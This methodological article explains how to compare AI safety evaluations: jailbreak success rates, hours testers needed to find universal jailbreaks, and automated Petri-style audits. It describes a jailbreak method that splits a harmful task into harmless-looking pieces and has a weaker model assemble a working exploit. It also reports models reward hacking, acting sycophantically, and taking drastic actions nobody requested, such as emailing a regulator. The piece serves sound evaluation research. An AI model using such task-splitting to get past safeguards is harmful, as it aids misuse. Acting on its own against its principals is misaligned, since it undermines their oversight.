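Comparisons between developers are usually much weaker. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's attack success rate of 31.5 percent. OpenAI's score measures resistance to known attacks in one setting, so higher is better. Anthropic's rate is the share of an adaptive attacker's attempts that succeeded across 129 browser environments, so lower is better. Subtracting 0.963 from 1 would put both figures on the same scale, but they still wouldn't be comparable because the attacks and settings differ.

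Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark comes closest to a shared test. OpenAI reports that 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1 and 4.8 percent for Opus 5 with the same number of attempts. The two companies' attack sets came from the same competitions and were nearly the same size (1,810 and 1,804).

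The results suggest that Fable 5.1 with its classifiers is harder to attack in this way than Astra with its safeguards. They don't show which underlying model is more robust, because the safeguards differ. Fable 5.1's rate also comes from only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs. The attacks are a fixed collection, so all 15 attempts use existing attacks and none can be adjusted in response to the model's replies. Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give false reassurance, since a model may resist known attacks but not new ones.

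OpenAI also cautions against comparing scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. For its cards, it reruns older models alongside the new one, and those results are the ones suitable for comparing models.

### Results by hours of expert work

Government testers often report how long it took them to get past a model's safeguards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described two searches for jailbreaks on the same model. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting against a narrow set of misuses.

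This comparison is fairly informative because the model was the same, but repeated searches would make it stronger. If breakthroughs occur at a constant rate, two equally hard tasks will differ this much, in this direction, about 3 percent of the time. A single duration is a very imprecise estimate of the average. For an observed time of six hours, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from less than two hours to more than 200.

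The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, and this one worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. Skilled testers could therefore defeat the safeguards within a working day. The biological safeguards took five hours, but the extra hour isn't evidence that the cybersecurity safeguards were slightly stronger, because the tests involved different systems and required different successes.

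The time testers need to find a flaw also depends on their access. OpenAI says it gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and have individual protections switched off. This access helps them find flaws before criminals do, but it makes their hours a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need. The hours from two tests are comparable only if the teams had similar skill and access and were looking for the same kind of success.

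Computing time is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. That figure measures effort, not the model's resistance. The security company Penligent writes that, according to the same card, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours. A large automated search evidently doesn't rule out attacks that human experts can find quickly.

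Trajectory Labs, an external tester of Fable 5.1, reported spending about 74 hours and sending more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. By Kaur's reasoning, the 6,500 requests do not count as 6,500 trials. To weigh the result, readers would need to know how many independent campaigns the requests formed and how often the same testers succeed against a model with a known weakness. Willison (2026) similarly argues that 6,000 failed prompt injections offered no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

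The success criterion affected this result too. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic concluded on review that its policy allowed the individual requests. In ten of these, the testers had split a harmful task into pieces that looked defensive or educational, and in four of those ten they obtained a working exploit with help from a weaker model. These four would be successes under a criterion that counted any contribution to a working exploit. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a similar disagreement. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

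### How to make a comparison valid

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend settling the threat model before testing. Evaluators should define success, choose estimands that would support the intended claim, and confirm that complying with each request would be harmful. They should also report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method, and correct for any substantial differences.

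A fair comparison of models under an adaptive attacker would use the same goals and the same maximum number of attempts for every model, with a new search on each. Evaluators would record the attempt at which each goal was first achieved, then plot the cumulative share of goals achieved against the number of attempts. Readers could then see whether two models' curves cross. Repeating the search from scratch would show how much the curve depends on the attacker's luck.

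A published attack success rate (ASR) can't be converted from one budget to another, so evaluators need to keep detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because existing logs were not detailed enough. They also found that papers often defined ASR ambiguously and the released code often left out the calculation.

Kaur's reporting template adds the unit that counts as one trial, the number of independent trials, and the success rates on reference models. Requiring these would make many red-team reports look less impressive, since thousands of probes might count as only a few campaigns. But a few campaigns with a good positive control can provide more evidence than thousands of prompts that would rarely expose either kind of model. In Kaur's figures, one campaign with success rates of 0.90 and 0.10 on the reference models provides as much evidence as about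 4,400 clean prompts when the two hypotheses are failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent.

### Red teaming without a score

Many red teams don't need a comparable ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming meant to find examples of harmful behaviour or unforeseen problems. Such a red team can change its methods halfway through, spend a week on one promising weakness and ignore the rest of the goals. A fixed budget and a representative set of goals would make it worse at finding new problems.

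An attack success rate can miss useful findings. Trajectory Labs' rate for complete exploits from Fable 5.1 alone was zero, but testers could split a task into permitted requests, hide the overall objective and have a weaker model assemble the pieces. That finding is more useful than the rate because developers can look for the same pattern across conversations and other testers can try it on other models.

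## How much of the score comes from an automated auditor

Expert red-teamers are scarce and slow, so developers also use one AI model, the auditor, to probe another, the target. Anthropic launched Petri, a widely used tool for this, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An automated auditor can hold thousands of conversations, but the target's score depends partly on which auditor tested it.

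### One seed, two conversations

A Petri audit starts with a seed instruction, a short text describing what to test. According to Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, *Inspect Petri*, the auditor then invents a user, writes a system prompt for the target and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns. If the target pushes back, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Anthropic lists further actions, such as creating fictional tools and making up their results. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a general one called "concerning".

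Suppose an auditor uses a seed to test whether a target will encourage a user who is having a manic episode. One target praises the user's plan to quit work and start a company, so the auditor has the user mention a large loan. Another suggests seeing a doctor, so the auditor rolls back the conversation and describes the plan more calmly. After a few turns, the two conversations share only the seed, so the targets have taken different tests, as in CAT. But nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the auditor's messages, so an evaluator can't correct for it.

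Rollbacks add to the problem because more cautious targets have to withstand more attempts. A target that complies at once may face one version of the conversation, while one that keeps refusing may face five.

### How much each of the three models matters

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the target, auditor and judge each affect the score. The goal was to compare models where no labelled safety benchmark exists, such as when a Norwegian public agency is choosing a chatbot. The paper's tool, SimpleAudit, uses the same three roles as Petri. The judge grades each conversation on a five-step severity scale, and the average becomes a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

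The main experiment used eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. The targets were Qwen3.5 models of three sizes (4, 9 and 35 billion parameters), each in a standard version and a version with its tendency to refuse removed. The auditors and judges came from the same family and had up to 122 billion parameters. Gautam and colleagues tested all 58 combinations in which the auditor and judge were at least as large as the target, and ran each one ten times.

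They then fitted a statistical model that predicts each score by adding an effect for the target, one for the auditor and one for the judge. The table gives the partial η² (eta squared) of each factor:

| Models included | Target | Auditor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local models only | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| With GPT-5 added as an auditor and judge | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Local models, standard targets only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

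Partial η² compares the variation that a factor explains with the variation that all three factors leave unexplained:

partial η² = explained by the factor / (explained by the factor + unexplained)

The shares in a row need not add up to one, because each has a different denominator. In the first row, if the unexplained variation is 100 units, the target explains about 107, the auditor 40 and the judge 33. The target's share is 107/(107 + 100), or 0.52, and its denominator excludes the variation explained by the auditor and the judge.

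These units are easier to compare than the shares. Among the local models, the auditor explained a little over a third as much variation as the target did. With GPT-5 included, it explained about three-quarters as much.

The shares also depend on which models are included. Including targets that no longer refuse requests makes the targets differ more than a typical set of candidates would. When only standard models were included, the target still had the largest share, but its lead over the auditor was smaller.

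### What cancels in a comparison

Gautam and colleagues argue that most differences between reliable judges shift every target's score by the same amount, which leaves the gaps between targets unchanged. For example, a strict judge that marks every conversation ten points lower would change two targets' scores from 70 and 60 to 60 and 50. The two largest local judges in their study usually came within one severity step of GPT-5's grade, but they passed, or rated as low severity, about 10 percent of the conversations that GPT-5 rated high or critical. When GPT-5 graded the conversations again, it did the same with 4 percent of those it had first rated high or critical.

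The smallest judge missed 44 percent of these serious cases, far more than a uniform shift in strictness would explain. Even for the better judges, Gautam and colleagues did not measure how much of the 0.25 cancels when targets are compared. A judge that makes more mistakes on one target than on another still creates a false gap between their scores.

Differences between auditors cancel out less when targets are compared. Stronger auditors lowered the standard targets' scores, but the stripped targets were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall. With GPT-5 as auditor, the standard targets all scored low, with almost no difference between them. A very weak auditor also hides differences, because it puts too little pressure on any target to reveal them. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend matching the auditor's ability to the range of targets, although a red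 team looking for flaws would want the strongest auditor available.

The partial η² figures (0.28 and 0.39) can't show how much of a comparison depends on the auditor. The fitted model gives each auditor a single effect that is the same for every target, so it cancels when targets are compared, just as a strict judge's effect does. If an auditor is harder on some targets than on others, the difference mostly ends up in the unexplained variation. The evidence that auditor differences don't cancel comes from the narrowing of the gaps under GPT-5. Adding an effect for each pairing of auditor and target to the model would measure this directly.

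### Eight scenarios and ten reruns

Ten reruns reduce the effect of chance in the conversations, but less than the published figures suggest. For the standard targets, a scenario's score from one run differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and its score from nine runs differed by 0.9. The second gap is bound to be small because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average, so it is weak evidence for Gautam and colleagues' conclusion that scores settle to within about one point by ten runs.

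One would expect gaps of 8.3 and 0.9 points if single runs had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The standard error would then be about 3.5 points for one scenario's ten-run average and, if the scenarios' errors were independent, about 1.2 points for the average of all eight scenarios.

Rerunning the same scenarios can't show how the results would change with different ones. Gautam and colleagues kept to a single set of eight scenarios because estimating how much the choice of set affects scores would have required many more sets and runs. Another of their experiments suggests that the effect can be very large. They compared the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. Across four Norwegian sets of scenarios, Qwen3.5 averaged 60 points and Gemma 3 averaged 44. Across three English sets, Qwen3.5 averaged 84 and Gemma 3 averaged 22, which increased Qwen3.5's lead from 16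 points to 62.

The choice of scenarios can also change which model looks safer. In a case study with 36 Norwegian scenarios, Borealis outscored Gemma 3 by 6.0 points at 27 billion parameters, with a standard error of about 2.2 points from rerun noise. Borealis also had a lower rate of critical failures overall (15.3 percent against 22.8). But in the language scenarios its rate was 3.8 points higher than Gemma 3's, so an agency that cared mainly about those scenarios might choose Gemma 3.

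The eight-scenario experiment is therefore good evidence that an auditor can affect the score almost as much as the target does. The exact shares apply only to those scenarios and models, and nearly all the models came from one family.

### The same check on Petri

Gautam and colleagues also ran Petri on the same scenarios, with auditors and judges of two sizes. On the "concerning" dimension, the target's partial η² was 0.20, and the auditor's and the judge's were each at most 0.16. This doesn't show that Petri depends less on its auditor than SimpleAudit does, because two similar auditors leave less room for differences than the four used with SimpleAudit.

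The "concerning" score also separated the standard version of each target from the stripped version. When one run of each was picked at random, the stripped version scored higher at least 99 percent of the time.

Other dimensions did worse. For "admirable", the judge's share (0.26) was higher than the target's (0.20). For "unprompted bizarre behaviour", the target's share was about 0.5, but the scores varied mainly with the target's size and did not reliably separate standard targets from stripped ones. A large target share therefore does not show that a score reflects the target's safety. Thirteen of the 38 dimensions never registered anything in these audits.

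### What the auditor knows

The same auditor can also produce different scores when it has different background material. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with two auditors (GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5) and two targets (Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). In some audits the auditor had no background material, in others it had a real codebase to draw on, and in others it had transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. Each combination had 20 audits of up to 60 turns, and a panel of three judges scored them.

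The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. The table shows the average scores on Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse:

| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok | DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
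| Grok | Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across all four pairs, the codebase multiplied the odds of a higher score by 0.28, and the transcripts multiplied them by 24.7. If 10 percent of ordinary audits scored above some level, about 3 percent would with the codebase and 73 percent would with the transcripts. When Grok was both auditor and target, the average score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, nearly the whole scale, even though the target had not changed.

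The increase in scores may have come from the benchmark paper's abstract rather than the transcripts it accompanied. The abstract describes what counts as cheating and how to provoke it, and most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues gave the auditors only the abstract. The increase disappeared when they used differently worded seeds for the same behaviour, but the codebase still lowered scores in three of the four pairs.

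In the sycophancy audits with GPT-5.6 as auditor, adding the codebase changed which target scored worse. Without it, DeepSeek scored 5.70 and Grok 3.35. With it, DeepSeek scored 4.10 and Grok 5.00. The second gap is small enough to be chance, so these audits don't show that Grok is more sycophantic when the auditor has the codebase. But the gap shifted by 3.25 points between the two conditions, or about three standard errors. With Grok as auditor, DeepSeek scored much worse than Grok with or without the codebase.

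This reversal was the most striking of many comparisons, so it may overstate the typical effect. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect of either resource on sycophancy or harmful compliance. They could not complete the harmful-compliance audits with GPT-5.6 as auditor because its safeguards blocked the task when it did not have the codebase.

An earlier experiment on audit realism gave a different result for reward hacking. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave auditors real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A model asked to pick the more realistic of an audit and a real conversation picked the audit 32.8 percent of the time, up from 4.6 percent, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The scoring scale may explain part of the disagreement. When Slater and colleagues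 applied Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no grading to their rerun of these scenarios, they found no significant effect either.

### When more realistic audits move models in opposite directions

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) describes an auditor that drafts several versions of each message and revises them using feedback from a copy of the target, to make the audit look more like real use. With this method, the average "concerning" score rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5.

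GPT-5.5's original score came largely from drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The more realistic audits replaced the situations that triggered those actions with harmful requests placed inside routine work, which Sonnet 4.6 went along with more often. The change moved the two models' scores in opposite directions, so its effect doesn't cancel out when they are compared.

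Each target gave feedback on its own audit, so some of the difference could come from the feedback. GPT-5.5 took the seed's purpose into account in its comments only 9 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.5's score also fell on the seeds where the audits stayed on topic.

An auditor may also be too mild for some purposes. In *ANCHOR*, which presents another auditing tool, Song and Qi (2026) argue that existing auditors underestimate catastrophic risk.

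### Relative and absolute scores

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms. The absolute values depend on how many seeds give the target a plausible chance to misbehave, and that number is largely arbitrary. If 20 of 181 seeds offer a chance to deceive, a target that always takes it deceives in 11 percent of audits. Adding 181 seeds that offer no such chance would halve the rate without any change in the target.

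Those extra seeds would not change the ranking, but other changes to the mix of seeds might. Suppose one target deceives customers in sales scenarios and another hides mistakes in coding scenarios. The target that misbehaves in the more common kind of scenario will look worse. Relative scores therefore also depend on the seeds, the auditor and the judge.

In its own comparison, Anthropic ran every target on all 181 seeds with each of two auditors, and three judges scored each transcript. That makes 1,086 scores per target, but they cover only 362 conversations. Using two auditors makes the average less dependent on either one. Reporting each auditor's results separately as well would show whether the targets rank in the same order under both.

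### Fixing what can be fixed

The simplest step towards a fair comparison is to give every target the same auditor, seeds, background material, judge and turn limit. This removes differences that the evaluator introduced, though the conversations can still differ. Meridian Labs suggests a companion tool, Petri Bloom, for measuring a single behaviour reproducibly.

Evaluators can also switch off rollbacks so that each audit has only one branch, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did for their main experiments. When they allowed rollbacks again, raised the limit from 30 to 235 turns and kept the worst branch, the "concerning" scores were higher than in single-branch audits for all three targets they tried. But some audits need rollbacks. Ahlqvist and colleagues dropped 32 of Petri's 181 seeds, some of them because they didn't work with a single branch.

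The turn limit matters too. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to compare versions of GPT-4.1 trained on differently filtered data. The version trained on data filtered with the paper's forecasting method scored slightly better than the one trained on unfiltered data when audits had up to 30 turns, but not when they had up to ten. However, the ten-turn audits covered the versions unevenly.

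### Comparing targets seed by seed

Chen and colleagues used the same 1,500 seeds for every version, subtracted the untrained model's score from the trained version's score on each seed, and averaged the differences. Some seeds produce high scores with almost any target, and this paired design removes the part of the score that both versions share.

As with shared benchmark items, if two targets' scores correlate at 0.5 across seeds, auditing both targets with the same seeds halves the number of audits needed to compare them with a given precision. Sharing seeds helps less if the auditor takes the two conversations in different directions, because this weakens the correlation.

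Even with pairing, the seeds are not independent of each other. There were 100 seeds for each of 15 kinds of misbehaviour, and scores within a kind tended to move together. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this, their intervals became 2.6 to 3.3 times wider, so the 1,500 audits were only as informative as about 140 to 220 independent ones.

With the wider intervals, none of the trained versions clearly differed from the untrained model. The version trained on forecast-filtered data scored 0.09 points worse than the untrained model, with an interval from 0.20 better to 0.40 worse. Its 0.12-point advantage over a version trained on a random half of the data was still barely distinguishable from zero, but its 0.04-point advantage over the version trained on unfiltered data was not.

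Repeated runs on the same seed show how much of a difference comes from the auditor's and target's random choices, but new seeds are usually more useful for drawing a general conclusion. Suppose the true gap between two targets varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each run adds noise of the same size. Ten runs on each of eight scenarios estimate the average gap with a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with 2.4 points for the same number of audits spread over 80 scenarios. A few repeats are still useful for measuring the noise.

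### Pooling the probes

Evaluators can also let the auditor search freely on several models, then test all of them on everything it found. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this to test a training method meant to stop a model from picking up bad traits from its training data. They worried that the traits might survive and reappear in response to unexpected prompts.

For each of two Qwen models, researchers trained four versions in different ways and ran 20 ten-turn Petri audits on each version. They pooled the 50 prompts that had drawn the most concerning replies from each version, then gave all the pooled prompts to every version and to the untrained model. Each model answered each prompt once, and the same judge scored all the replies.

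The final test is no longer adaptive because all the models get the same prompts. These prompts serve the same purpose as anchor items, so an evaluator can compare failure rates directly. The auditor's choices still determine which prompts are in the pool, and a pool of single prompts loses any pressure that the auditor built up over earlier turns.

The pool also biases the comparison against the models that the auditor probed to build it. Suppose all five models are equally safe overall, but each has its own weak spots. Each fails half the time on prompts that the auditor found by probing it, and 10 percent of the time on prompts found by probing the others. The pool contains 50 prompts from each of four models and none from the fifth. Those four models each fail on 20 percent of the pool and the fifth fails on 10 percent, so the fifth looks twice as safe only because the auditor never searched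 for its weak spots.

In Riché and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model had this advantage. Even so, the pool did not raise the misalignment rates of versions trained with the new method significantly above the untrained model's rate. The bias worked against those versions, so it can't explain their good result. Riché and colleagues still call the result weak evidence, because the search may have missed a hidden trigger.

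A fairer pool would include equal numbers of prompts from equally long searches on every model. When a new model comes out, the evaluator can compare it with an older one using only prompts found on models other than these two. In the example, both would then fail 10 percent of the time. The evaluator should also exclude prompts found on close relatives of either model, because a prompt found on one version of a model is likely to work on other versions.
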